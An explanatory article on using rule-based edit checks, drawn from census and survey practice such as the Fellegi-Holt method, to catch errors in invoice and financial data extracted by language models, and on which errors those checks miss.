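# Rule-based checks on data extracted by language models: what they catch and what they miss

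## How documents become data, and the two ways a value can be wrong

Document extraction means reading a document, such as an invoice, a contract or a tax form, and entering its contents into a database. The values from one document make up a record, and each value is a field. Clerks did this by hand for most of its history, but many organisations now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which take in a page and return its contents as labelled values. To avoid rereading every page, organisations run the records through edit rules, which are fixed conditions that valid records always or nearly always satisfy. For example, the lines of an invoice should add up to its total.

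Long before language models, census and survey offices wrote edit rules to clean up questionnaires, first as instructions for clerks and later as computer programs. An office with millions of forms has much the same problem as a company with millions of invoices. People fill in forms wrongly, typists mistype the answers, and no office can check every answer with the household or firm that gave it. Over decades these offices have studied how to write rules that don't contradict each other, how many flagged values are wrong, and which errors the rules miss. A good deal of this experience applies to records that a model filled in, because a rule that compares a total with its parts works the same way whoever filled in the numbers. The pattern of mistakes may differ, though, because typists drop digits or hit neighbouring keys, while a language model tends to produce something that looks right.

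### One invoice, from page to record

Take an invoice with three lines:

| | Quantity | Unit price | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line 1 | 4 | 30.00 | 120.00 |
| Line 2 | 5 | 15.10 | 75.50 |
| Line 3 | 2 | 24.00 | 48.00 |
| Subtotal | | | 243.50 |
| Tax at 20% | | | 48.70 |
| Total | | | 292.20 |

The page also carries the supplier's name, a date in the form 03/04/2026, an invoice number and the bank account to pay.

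The company that receives it first needs a schema, a list of the names and types of the fields it wants (the total is a number, the invoice date is a date). It sends the page and the schema to a model, which returns the values in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs each field name with a value. A program then checks the format (whether the text parses, all the fields are there, and the total is a number). The edit rules come next. A record that passes them goes into the accounts system, and a record that fails goes to a person, who compares it with the page.

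In *MADP*, Gosmar and Zenezini (2026) describe a working version of this route that had processed 955 business documents by January 2026. An image classifier identifies the supplier from the top 40% of the page, a second component splits batches into single documents, and a parser turns each page into structured text. A language model then extracts the fields and gives each a confidence score. A validator checks the format of dates, amounts and tax numbers, and checks that subtotal plus tax equals the total within a tolerance, that the invoice date comes before the due date, and that the tax rate is a legal one. Documents that fail, or whose confidence falls below a threshold (typically 80 to 90%), go to a reviewer. When the sums agree, the system raises its confidence in the fields involved to near certainty, so a value the model extracted with only moderate confidence can skip review.

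They also measured what each stage contributes, on 100 documents, counting a document as correct only if every required field was right. A language model working directly on the PDF got 60.0% right. Adding the classifier, splitter and parser raised that to 90.0%, the automatic rules to 92.5%, and human reviewers to 98.5%. The rules' 2.5-point gain is only two or three documents, so I wouldn't rely on the exact figure. Still, most of the improvement came from preparing the page well, and adding human reviewers helped more than twice as much as adding the rules. The reviewers looked at about 15% of documents, for about 45 seconds each.

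Banks build pipelines with the same structure. *LAVA* (Shu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one from BMO Financial Group for work such as payroll audits and loan underwriting. The pipeline looks up the rules that apply to a document, extracts the fields, adds further metadata and finishes with arithmetic checks that an auditor can trace.

### Which fields the arithmetic touches

Six equations hold on the sample invoice. On each of its three lines, quantity times price equals the line amount. The line amounts add up to the subtotal, the tax is 20% of the subtotal, and the subtotal plus tax equals the total. Peppol, a network for exchanging electronic invoices, publishes the same formulas in a more general form, with terms for discounts, extra charges and amounts already paid, and instructions on when to round to two decimals.

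| Fields | How many | Equations that contain each one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantities and unit prices | 6 | 1 |
| Line amounts | 3 | 2 |
| Subtotal | 1 | 3 |
| Tax rate | 1 | 1 |
| Tax | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |
| Supplier, date, invoice number, bank account | 4 | 0 |

So the arithmetic involves 13 of the 17 fields, and the other four include the two that determine who gets paid. A wrong bank account can cost the company the whole 292.20, while a misread unit price costs it only the difference.

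The European rules for electronic invoices, which Denmark's e-invoicing system, Nemhandel, publishes, show the same split. The amounts must balance, so the total with tax has to equal the total without tax plus the tax, and the other sums must agree in the same way. The invoice number and date only have to be present, as does the payment account if the buyer is to pay by credit transfer. Some account numbers include check digits, which catch most misread digits, but a different genuine account number would also pass.

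### Well formed, faithful to the page, true

We can ask separately whether a record is well formed, whether it matches the page, and whether the page is true. People easily mistake a yes to one question for a yes to the next.

An extraction error is a difference between the record and the document, such as when the page has 15.10 and the record has 15.70, or when the model enters the customer's name as the supplier. In a source error, the record matches the document, but the document is wrong about the world, by mistake or by design. For example, if the supplier delivered four units of the second item but billed for five, a record with 5 × 15.10 = 75.50 copies the document correctly, and the company pays 18.12 too much, including tax. Rereading the page is enough to settle an extraction error, but a source error requires outside evidence, such as a delivery note or a call to the warehouse.

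Both kinds of error can be silent, which means the wrong value passes every rule. The overbilled line is a silent error because all six equations hold. The date is also a silent error if the supplier meant 3 April and the model returned 4 March. The price misread as 15.70 isn't silent, because 5 × 15.70 is 78.50 and the line amount is 75.50. In Gosmar and Zenezini's test, the 1.5% of documents still wrong at the end must contain either silent errors or reviewers' mistakes.

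*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a design that checks separately whether a value matches the page and whether it satisfies the rules. The software first searches the document for the extracted value, exactly and then approximately, and looks for it near a label such as "Amount Due:". Not finding the value anywhere on the page is the strongest available sign that the model made it up. The software then tests the value against the other fields. The search would catch an invented invoice number, which checking the arithmetic cannot. Neither check tests whether the supplier billed honestly.

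In 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on a dataset that contained both kinds of error. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used a language model to find Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The script sent the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked for details including its total value. The model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, but ProPublica found that some were worth as little as $35,000. The model sometimes made an extraction error by picking up an irrelevant number from the page, and sometimes repeated a source error by reporting a misleadingly large amount from an outdated version of the contract that the script had supplied. Sahil Lavingia, who wrote the script, said that the department's staff later corrected the amounts.

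A $34 million federal contract is not unusual, so the figure would pass a format check and probably a generous upper limit. Anyone who sorted the column would have seen the same figure about 1,100 times, but no single record shows the repetition. The correct amounts were already in a public spending database.

### What a valid format says about the values

Models used to wrap their JSON in conversational text or leave out fields. Providers have largely fixed this by restricting the model to output that fits the schema. OpenAI's guide to this feature, *Structured Outputs*, promises responses that match the schema, except in cases such as refusals and answers cut off at the length limit. It warns that the output "can still contain mistakes". The guide also says developers must mark every field as required, so the model fills in fields that are missing from the page unless the developer explicitly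 allows an empty value.

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that return a valid format also return correct values. They gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and compared each returned value with a verified answer. The sources were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 scanned or digital document pages and 115 recorded meetings. The models received all of these as text, so the scores exclude errors in reading images or audio. A value counted as correct only if it matched exactly, and an output that broke the schema scored zero.

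| Source | Best model on values | Values right | Valid JSON from the same model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% |
| Page images, as transcripts | Gemma-4-31B | 67.2% | 99.5% |
| Meetings, as transcripts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% |

The gap is wider for other models. On text, GPT-5.4 produced valid output almost every time, but only 48.6% of its records were entirely correct. On the meetings, Qwen3-30B's output was valid JSON 99.1% of the time, but only 19.7% of its values were correct.

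These are not error rates for invoices. The text questions require a model to join facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, which is harder than copying a total, and most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off. Exact matching also counts some correct answers as wrong, such as "First of December" where the answer key has "December 1st", or a correct list in a different order. With partial credit for shared words, the best meeting score rises from 23.7% to 46.4%. But some of the errors are real and hard to detect. In one meeting, the group gave its target market as ages 15 to 35, and a model returned 25 to 35, a plausible range that only someone with the transcript could tell is wrong.

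If format and correctness were closely linked, forcing the format should improve the values. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, tested this on 995 synthetic office emails, such as sick-leave requests and equipment loans, with 22 open models of between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. One setting put the schema and an example in the prompt. Another did the same and also made the software enforce the schema. Across all the models:

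| | Schema in the prompt | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs that failed outright | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Records right in full | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Enforcement almost eliminated failed outputs, and the number of fully correct records fell slightly. Some of the extra wrong values must come from outputs that used to fail and now parse, but that can't explain why the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 433 emails entirely right without enforcement and only 364 with it. The counts probably overstate the errors, since one of the five tasks asks for a free-text description of a computer fault, where a harmless rewording can count as a deviation. Singh and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment, with three models on the meeting transcripts, and found that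 enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Enforcing a schema mostly turns visible failures into records that look finished but still need checking.

Newer systems do much better than 83% on real business documents. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 documents, including financial filings, insurance forms and invoices. It scored them with F1, which combines the share of returned values that are right with the share of expected values that were returned. The best system, which is Zhang and colleagues' own product, reached 95.6% overall and 96.6% on documents of up to ten pages. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 came close, at 93.6% and 95.7%. The weak scores came mostly from long documents, where many systems stopped before the end of a list. On dense forms, systems typically made up a value for a blank field,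 or put a plausible date or amount in the wrong place because the page held several in the same format.

If the sample invoice were as hard as the average short document in that test, 96.6% accuracy would mean an average of 0.58 wrong values across its 17 fields, or more than one for every two invoices. Errors cluster in difficult documents, so many invoices would have none and a few would have several. Nearly all of these errors would be in valid JSON, so the edit rules would have to find them.

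## How edit rules are designed and how they locate an error

An edit rule passes or fails the fields it covers as a group. If the lines of an invoice don't add up to the subtotal, one of those numbers is wrong or a line is missing, but the failed sum doesn't show which. So besides writing rules that wrong records fail, statistical offices have had to work out from the failures which field to distrust.

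### Four kinds of rule

| Kind | What has to hold | In a survey | On the sample invoice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Range | One field lies within bounds | Age is between 0 and 120 | The total is between 0 and 10,000 |
| Ratio | One field divided by another lies within bounds | Yearly wages per employee are between $1,000 and $1,000,000 | An item's price is between 0.8 and 1.25 times its price on the last order |
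| Balance | Parts add up to a total | The acres in each field add up to the farm's total | The line amounts add up to 243.50 |
| Logical | A value in one field excludes values in another | Anyone under 15 is single | If the supplier is British, the tax rate is 0%, 5% or 20% |

The age and acreage examples come from Dania Ferguson's chapter in the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994), a collection of papers by government statisticians. The wage bounds come from Kim, Cox and colleagues (2014), in *Simultaneous Edit-Imputation for Continuous Microdata*. The invoice's line equations, such as 5 × 15.10 = 75.50, multiply instead of adding, but they work like balance rules because the two sides must be equal, apart from rounding.

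Business surveys rely almost entirely on ratio and balance rules. Winkler and Garcia (2009), in *Determining a Set of Edits*, report that these made up 99.9% of the rules for numerical data at the US Census Bureau and Statistics Canada, based on what colleagues at the two offices told them in 1995. An annual business survey typically has about a hundred fields and thirty or more balance rules, according to De Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus (2011), in *The editing of statistical data*.

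Rules also differ in what a failure means. No valid record breaks a hard rule, so a failure proves that something is wrong. For example, a firm's total costs must equal the sum of its staff, capital, transport and other costs, and the invoice's subtotal and tax must add up to its total. A record that breaks a soft rule is only suspicious. De Waal and colleagues give the example of a rule that a firm's turnover per employee may not exceed ten times last year's figure. A firm that laid off nearly all its staff could break that rule even if its figures were correct. The price comparison on the invoice is soft for the same reason, since prices sometimes jump.

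Statistical offices treat some rules as hard even though true records occasionally break them. Winkler, in *State of Statistical Data Editing and Current Research Problems*, calls the rule against married people under 16 a compromise. Enforcing it makes a few true records false but corrects many more.

### The records that pass every rule

A record has to satisfy all the rules at once, and Kim and colleagues use the term "feasible region" for the set of records that do. Suppose a record has only two fields, a subtotal and a total, so that each record is a point on a plane. Range rules on both fields limit acceptable records to a rectangle. A rule that the total must be between 1 and 1.27 times the subtotal limits them to a wedge, and the feasible region is where the two overlap.

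Balance rules exclude far more combinations of values. With the subtotal, tax and total as three axes, all records that satisfy the equations for the tax and the total lie on a single line. The sample invoice is on that line at (243.50, 48.70, 292.20), but so is (100, 20, 120), which is a valid record of some other invoice.

Rules can also combine to imply a rule that none of them states. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with three numbers that must not decrease from one to the next, and the same applies to dates. Suppose that delivery can't come before the order, and the invoice can't come before delivery. A record has the order on the 6th, the delivery on the 4th and the invoice on the 2nd, so it breaks both rules. Although the delivery date appears in both, changing it alone can't fix the record, because together the rules require that the invoice not come before the order. At least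 two of the three dates must be wrong.

A requirement like this, which follows from the written rules without being one of them, is an implied rule.

### Fellegi and Holt's method

Clerks used to correct failures one rule at a time. Winkler and Garcia recount that a correction made to satisfy one rule could cause the record to fail another it had passed, and a clerk might change the same field repeatedly. In 1976 Ivan Fellegi of Statistics Canada and D. Holt of the University of Southampton published a paper, reprinted in the United Nations volume, with a method that avoids this. The method aims to make each record satisfy all the rules by changing as few fields as possible.

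They start by writing every rule as a list of forbidden combinations. One of their examples is the rule that anyone who is 15 or younger, or who attends elementary school, must be single and can't be the head of the household. It breaks down into four:

- aged 15 or under, and head of the household
- aged 15 or under, and not single
- in elementary school, and head of the household
- in elementary school, and not single

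Survey specialists can add or delete lines in a list of forbidden combinations without having a programmer rewrite anything. Arithmetic rules also fit this format, but awkwardly, because for any two acreages, every total other than their sum must be forbidden.

The next step is to derive the implied rules. The procedure takes a field and two or more rules that mention it, then pools all the values of that field that those rules forbid. For every other field, it keeps only the values that the rules have in common. If the pooled values include every possible value of the chosen field, that field no longer matters, and the values kept for the other fields form a new forbidden combination. The procedure repeats this, using the new rules as well as the old ones, until it finds no new rules. Fellegi and Holt proved that it finds every implied rule that the last step needs.

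The last step is to list every rule the record fails, written or implied, and find the smallest group of fields that includes at least one field from each failed rule. Fellegi and Holt proved that changing only these fields can always make the whole record pass, though choosing the new values is a separate step.

Their small example has three fields: age (0–14 or 15 and over), marital status (single, married, divorced, widowed or separated) and relationship to the head of the household (head, spouse or other). Its two rules are the child-marriage rule, which forbids anyone aged 0–14 from having ever married, and the spouse rule, which allows only someone currently married to be the head's spouse.

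Now take a record with age 0–14, married, spouse of the head. It passes the spouse rule and fails the child-marriage rule, which mentions age and marital status, so either could be the mistake. But see what happens if we keep the age and the relationship and try every marital status:

| Marital status | Child-marriage rule | Spouse rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Married | Fails | Passes |
| Single | Passes | Fails |
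| Divorced, widowed or separated | Fails | Fails |

No marital status would make the record valid. The child-marriage rule forbids a child from being married, divorced, widowed or separated, and the spouse rule forbids a spouse from being single, divorced, widowed or separated. Together they exclude all five values, which implies a new rule that nobody aged 0–14 can be the spouse of the head, whatever their marital status. The record fails both this implied rule and the child-marriage rule. Age is the only field in both, so changing the age is the only way to repair the record with a single change.

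The same reasoning applies to the sample invoice, where the price of 15.10 was misread as 15.70. Only that line's equation fails, which leaves the quantity, the price and the amount as possible errors.

The line amount is also part of the subtotal, so replacing it with quantity × price gives an implied rule, 120.00 + quantity × price + 48.00 = subtotal. The record fails this rule because the left side is 246.50 and the subtotal is 243.50. The rule doesn't include the line amount, so changing the amount alone can't repair the record. If the company also requires whole-number quantities, changing the quantity alone can't repair it either, because 75.50 ÷ 15.70 is about 4.81. That leaves the price, and 75.50 ÷ 5 gives 15.10, the price on the page.

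### When the fewest changes are the wrong changes

The rules don't prove that the age was wrong in the household example. The record might describe a ten-year-old son of the head of household, with both the marital status and the relationship wrong. Fellegi and Holt preferred the smallest change partly because it keeps as much of the original data as possible, and partly because one error is more likely than two if errors are rare.

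If each field is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then each additional field that an explanation assumes is wrong multiplies its likelihood by p/(1 − p). The best system in Zhang and colleagues' test of document extraction got roughly 3.4% of values wrong on short documents. At that rate, an error in one particular field alone is about 28 times as likely as errors in that field and one other particular field.

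Offices can also allow for some fields being less reliable than others by giving each field a weight and looking for the set of fields with the smallest total weight. Scholtus (2016), in *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization*, uses the weight ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of the error. This is 2.20 when p is 10% and 3.89 when p is 2%. If errors are independent, the explanation with the smallest total weight is then the most probable one.

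Errors in different fields often aren't independent, because one mistake can make two fields wrong. *A MIP approach for a generalised data editing problem* (Daalmans and Scholtus, 2018) gives the example of a record with the values 5, 15 and 10, where the first two should add up to the third. Changing the 15 to 5 or the 10 to 20 fixes the sum. But if the true values were 5, 10 and 15, and whoever filled in the form swapped the last two, either change would make the record add up but leave it wrong.

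A person would probably notice that two values had been swapped. When Statistics Netherlands had the same business data edited by hand and by computer, many of the differences arose because the human editors swapped a cost with the matching revenue or moved part of an amount from one field to another. Scholtus therefore proposed counting a swap, a transfer or a change of sign as one correction.

To test this, Scholtus generated records with five fields and nine rules and added errors, more than half of them swaps, transfers and wrong signs. This produced 1,025 faulty records with one to three errors each. The original method failed to identify exactly the right set of wrong values in 24% of them without weights and 32% with weights, although the weights were meant to help. The new method, which counts each special correction as a single change, failed in 13% without weights and 17% with them.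 The mix of errors favoured the new method by design.

I expect lost lines to be a bigger problem than swaps for language models, because many systems in Zhang and colleagues' test cut lists short. Suppose the model drops the third line of the sample invoice, so the record has line amounts of 120.00 and 75.50 and a subtotal of 243.50. Changing the subtotal would also mean changing the tax and the total, which is three changes. Changing the price and amount on one line takes only two, since the second line could become 5 × 24.70 = 123.50 or the first could become 4 × 42.00 = 168.00. The method picks out a price and an amount that the model read correctly, because the mistake is a missing line.

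The method also ignores evidence outside the failed rules. Kim and colleagues give the example of a pregnant man aged 40. Changing either the sex or the pregnancy status would fix the record with one correction, so they tie. Few women of 40 are pregnant, so a man who isn't pregnant is the better guess, but the method doesn't consider age because it isn't in the failed rule.

They also ran a simulation in which errors were common. In the faulty records, an average of 2.8 of the nine fields were wrong, but the fewest-changes method altered only 1.7. After the corrections, the estimated average of one field was more than three times its true value. When they told the software which fields were wrong and left everything else the same, the estimate was almost exactly right, so the error came from picking the wrong fields. This was a very hard test, because nearly a third of the values in the faulty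 records were wrong, far more than a good extraction system would produce.

The original method treats every rule as hard. In *An error localisation problem with hard and soft edits*, Scholtus points out that it therefore can't make meaningful use of soft rules. If the rule set included the price comparison on the invoice, the method would change a value every time a price jumped, even if the supplier really had raised it.

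### Building and testing a rule set

Most rules come from people who know the subject. An analyst who has worked on wage surveys for years knows roughly what factory workers earn, and an accounts clerk knows which suppliers add a delivery charge.

Winkler and Garcia also describe ways of finding rules in the data. For numbers, they take pairs of fields with a correlation of at least 0.4, since the ratio of two loosely related fields varies too much to be useful. They calculate the ratio for every record and look at the lowest and highest 2%. If follow-up shows that many of those records are wrong, those cutoffs are sensible bounds for the office to use. Extreme ratios also help locate errors. If a firm's wage bill is out of line with both its headcount and its hours worked, the wage bill is more likely to be wrong than either of the other two.

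For categorical fields, rule designers list the combinations of three fields that occur in 0.1% to 1% of records and ask an expert about any that look odd, then move on to rarer combinations if necessary. If someone has already cleaned a similar file, a combination that appears in the raw file but never in the clean one is a candidate for a new rule.

Bounds usually need to differ between groups. In Ferguson's example, a farm listed as a large operation should have more than 500 acres, a bound that would make no sense for small farms. The US Census of Manufactures has separate rules for each industry. For invoices, the natural group is the supplier, or the supplier and the item, because a normal price for a box of paper would be far too low for a printer.

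Once there are dozens of rules, nobody can tell by reading them whether they contradict each other. Fellegi and Holt's derivation can test for this. If it produces an implied rule that forbids some value of a single field, whatever the other fields contain, then either that value should never have been on the list of permitted ones or the rules contradict each other. An office can run this test before it receives any forms. The derivation also identifies redundant rules, which follow from the others and so can't catch any record that the others miss.

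Deriving the implied rules can take a lot of computing. In an example Winkler gives, 30 rules on 10 fields might produce 400 implied ones. On the computers of the late 1990s, deriving the implied rules for 250 rules about categories could take a day, and a large survey might need 750 such rules. Newer software avoids the derivation. Daalmans and Scholtus write the problem as an optimisation that standard programs can solve: minimise w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, where wᵢ is the weight of field i and δᵢ is 1 if the field changes and 0 if it doesn't, provided the changed record satisfies every rule. An invoice has so few rules that computing time is hardly a concern.

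A missing rule is harder to notice than a contradictory one. In the United Nations volume, Emiliano García Rubio and Vicente Peirats Cuesta of Spain's statistical institute describe a test with an invented employment survey. They took records that passed every rule, damaged values at random, and ran the Fellegi–Holt method. They compared the result with dropping the failed records and giving the rest more weight. They scored each approach by how far the spread of answers ended up from the original.

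On the question about looking for work, editing scored 12 and dropping the records scored 4. This surprised the researchers, who looked for a mistake and found that they had left out two of the rules about which questions each person should answer. With those rules added, editing scored 1 and dropping the records scored 7. The error rates also differed between the two runs, so the missing rules may not account for the whole change.

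The second run also shows that the method needs a field to appear in several rules to locate errors in it reliably. Employment status determines which questions come next, so many rules involve it. It had 6,504 errors, and the software changed 6,495 values. Another field, which shared rules with only one or two others, had 6,620 errors and 1,832 changes, and editing it gave no better results than dropping the records. When two fields conflict and no other rule involves either of them, changing either one is an equally small fix, so the choice between them is arbitrary. For the same reason, a wrong subtotal on the sample invoice is easier to locate than a wrong unit price.

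### Old bank balance sheets

Economists used the same kinds of rule on scanned documents before language models were good enough to read them. In *Digitizing Historical Balance Sheet Data*, Correia and Luck (2022) used optical character recognition, which turns images of letters and digits into text, to read more than 100,000 balance sheets of American national banks from 1867 to 1904. Even if the software gets 95% of characters right, a table of ten six-digit numbers contains at least one error 95.4% of the time.

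The main checks are balance rules. The assets must add up to total assets, the liabilities and equity must add up to their own total, and the two totals must be equal. Other rules came from banking law, which required banks to hold minimum levels of capital, reserves and bonds. A bank's certified capital was hard to change, so under a soft rule, any change from one year to the next was a reason to recheck the figure. Labels had to come from a known list, and no number could start with a zero. A check that compares records required each bank's charter number to appear exactly once a year.

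Typing in a page by hand took about 20 minutes. Correcting the output of ordinary recognition software took eight, and Correia and Luck's full process cut that to about one. For all 37,000 pages, that meant roughly 600 hours of work instead of 12,300 by hand. They don't separate the effect of the rules from that of the other improvements, such as straightening and cleaning the images. They also warn that the approach suits some documents less well, such as lists of share prices, which have few internal relationships to check.

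When a page broke a rule, Correia and Luck had a person compare the scan with the extracted numbers side by side, instead of having software work out which field was wrong. Fellegi and Holt also thought it better to go back to the questionnaire or the respondent, where possible, than to let a computer make up a value. Census offices often couldn't afford to do this. A company that has just received an invoice still has the page, so it can use a calculation of the fewest changes only to decide where to look first.

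### Rules proposed by a language model

Writing rules takes time and expertise. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (Akella, Narayanam and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to write them for any table. It first sets aside the rows that look statistically unusual, so that the model mostly sees clean data. Google's Gemma-3-12B then proposes rules about, for example, permitted values, formats and relationships between columns, and refines them using summaries of each column. A second model, Qwen-2.5-Coder, turns each rule into a short program that runs over the whole table. This takes much less computation than asking a model about every row.

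Some of the proposed rules contradicted each other or were too narrow. In a table of hospital data, one rule allowed only "Male" and "Female" in the gender column, while another also allowed "Other". The model was given different samples of rows in different rounds, and each rule fitted its own sample. Another two rules applied to the same date column, but one required a full date and time and the other required only a four-digit year. No value could pass both, so every row would have failed at least one. Akella and colleagues also describe a rule that required a latitude between 40.71271 and 40.71279, a strip about nine metres wide.

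These are old mistakes. The latitude rule wrongly uses the range of a sample as the range of all valid values. To avoid this, Winkler and Garcia want someone to check whether unusual records are wrong before setting a bound. The two date rules contradict each other in a way that Fellegi and Holt's derivation would expose.

Akella and colleagues use Gemma, the language model that wrote the rules, to remove bad ones. It looks for conflicts among rules for the same columns and recommends which to drop, then labels each remaining rule as, for example, a duplicate, ambiguous, too specific or likely to raise false alarms. They chose this approach because existing logical tools handle only some types of rule. But the model is then checking its own rules, and it is not guaranteed to find every conflict. One of their sample rules for a breast cancer dataset requires the score for normal nucleoli to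 be lower than the score for mitoses (dividing cells), a requirement with no obvious medical basis.

The system was tested on ten public tables with 10%, 20% or 30% of the cells damaged, and its ability to find the damaged cells was measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It beat eight other detection methods in most of the 30 combinations of table and damage level. Its scores ranged from 0.97 on a table of research articles to between 0.29 and 0.34 on a table of tax records. Setting aside the unusual rows first could raise the score considerably. On a table of soil measurements with 30% of the cells damaged, the score was 0.80 with that step and 0.04 without it.

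The damage consisted of typing errors, blanks, swapped cells and random noise. Many of these errors look wrong on their own, so they are easier to catch than the plausible values a language model tends to produce when it misreads a document. The system also writes rules for only one table at a time. A company that wanted rules for its invoices would still need someone who knows its suppliers to review the rules before using them.

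## What passing an arithmetic check proves

Most records pass the rules, so a company needs to know how reliable a passing record is. Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice pipeline treats the extracted fields as nearly certain when the sums agree. In *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) ran a language model over receipts, kept the records whose numbers added up, and trained other models on those records as if they were correct.

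A random misreading is unlikely to leave a sum intact, so a correct sum suggests that the model read the numbers correctly. This inference depends on four conditions. Every misread number must affect at least one sum. Two misreadings must rarely cancel out. Misreadings must be independent, so that one doesn't make a matching one more likely. And the model must have read the total correctly, because the software compares everything else with it.

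### Errors that leave every sum intact

Balance rules have a compact mathematical form. Put the amounts of a record in a list x. Each rule multiplies every amount by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and requires a particular answer. With the coefficients in a table A and the required answers in a list b, the rules together become Ax = b. For the six amounts on the sample invoice, A and b are:

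| Rule | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Subtotal | Tax | Total | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines add up to the subtotal | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax is 20% of the subtotal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtotal plus tax is the total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The first row works out as 120.00 + 75.50 + 48.00 − 243.50 = 0.

Suppose the true amounts x satisfy the rules Ax = b, and the model returns x + e, where e lists the errors and is mostly zeros. Then A(x + e) = Ax + Ae = b + Ae, so the record passes exactly when Ae = 0. Whether the record passes therefore depends only on the errors and the rules.

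If only one amount is wrong, the check always fails, because each of the six amounts has a nonzero coefficient in at least one rule. For example, if the model returns 78.50 for line 2, the only nonzero entry in e is 3.00, and the first rule gives 3.00 instead of 0.

Two wrong amounts can pass. Reading line 1 as 130.00 and line 2 as 65.50 adds ten and takes ten away, and the subtotal still agrees. Swapping the amounts of lines 1 and 3 also leaves the sum alone. On this invoice the other three equations, quantity times price for each line, would catch both mistakes, since 4 × 30.00 is neither 130.00 nor 48.00. They don't catch everything, though:

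- If the model moves a whole line, so that the quantity, price and amount of one item end up beside another item's name, all six equations hold.
- If it swaps the quantity and price on line 1, the record shows 30 units at 4.00 instead of 4 units at 30.00. The product is the same, and a rule that quantities must be whole numbers doesn't help.
- If it loses the decimal point everywhere, so that 292.20 becomes 29,220 and each price and amount is a hundred times too large, everything still adds up. Because b is all zeros, any multiple of a valid set of amounts is also valid.

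An arithmetic check can't catch an error in a field that isn't part of any sum, such as the bank account.

Bookkeepers have long known about errors like these. A trial balance lists the balances of all a firm's accounts, and total debits must equal total credits. *3.4 Verification of accounting records*, part of a syllabus from the English exam board AQA, lists six kinds of error that a balanced trial balance doesn't reveal, including leaving out a transaction altogether, entering the same wrong amount on both sides, posting to the wrong customer's account, and making two mistakes that cancel out.

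### How many errors touch a sum at all

The sample invoice is unusually well covered, with 13 of its 17 fields in at least one equation. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) measured coverage on real company accounts, using the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large American companies. Panda made 1,942 faulty sets of accounts by changing one number in each by 0.5% to 20%, then ran a program that checked 15 accounting relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity.

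The program caught 52.8% of the errors. The ones it missed were in numbers that none of its rules checked. They can't have been cancelled out by other errors, because each set of accounts contained only one. The program caught every error in the group that tested links between statements, such as net income, which appears in two of them. It caught 31% of the errors in sums within a statement and 14% of those in comparisons with the previous year. At the tightest tolerance, it caught changes of under 1% about as often as changes of over 20%.

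The overall figure depends on the mix of errors that Panda chose. Expanding the checks to 30 relationships let the program catch every error, but it also flagged all 43 correct sets of accounts because some of the added rules were false. One required capital expenditure to equal all cash used for investing, but that total also includes things like buying other companies.

Tolerances let more errors through. When Panda allowed the two sides of a rule to differ by 1%, the share of errors caught fell to 38.6%, and at 5% it fell to 21.5%.

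The errors that matter on invoices may not involve amounts. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the Singapore bank OCBC, describe a system they built to predict which extracted values are wrong. It combined 34 signals, including the value's position on the page, the sharpness of the print and whether net plus tax equals gross. They report that the rule checks added little on their invoices and order forms because the errors were well formed. In one case a model took the time of printing for the date of issue, and in another it confused the sender with the customer, and neither field is part of a sum that an arithmetic check could test.

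### Passing with fields missing

In *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), an extractor got 94% of fields right and passed 93% of its consistency checks. Those figures are close, but pass rate and accuracy can also be far apart, as Hemmer and colleagues' results show. A company without verified answers could therefore be misled if it used the pass rate to estimate accuracy.

The study used two public collections of receipts, CORD and SROIE, and a schema of 53 fields. A record passed if its format was valid, each extracted value appeared somewhere in the scanned text, and the arithmetic was correct. The study tested small open models from the company Mistral without further training, and also trained one of them on correctly labelled receipts.

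| Receipts | Model | Records that passed | Passing records with every field right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORD | Pixtral-12B, untrained | 44.0% | 4.5% |
| CORD | Ministral-8B, trained on receipts | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| SROIE | Pixtral-12B, untrained | 19.9% | 0.0% |
| SROIE | Ministral-8B, trained on receipts | 46.4% | 25.3% |

Passing the check was some evidence that a record was right. For the trained model on CORD, 83.5% of the records that passed were entirely right, compared with 74.0% of all records. But neither 83.5% nor 25.3% is close to certainty. The standard is strict, because one wrong item name makes the whole record wrong and arithmetic checks can't detect wrong names. The models are also much weaker than the best current ones.

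The rest of the gap comes from how the software applied the rules, which could affect a stronger model too. The software skips any equation with a missing field, and it also works out missing values from the others. If a model returns the line items but no total, the software adds up the lines to get one, so the total necessarily matches them. A record can therefore pass because it is nearly empty, and, as Hemmer and colleagues note, a model is more likely to break a rule the more fields it tries to extract.

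The arithmetic check also allowed the two sides of an equation to differ by 0.5%, to absorb rounding. On the sample invoice, that tolerance is 1.46, so a total misread as 293.20 would pass.

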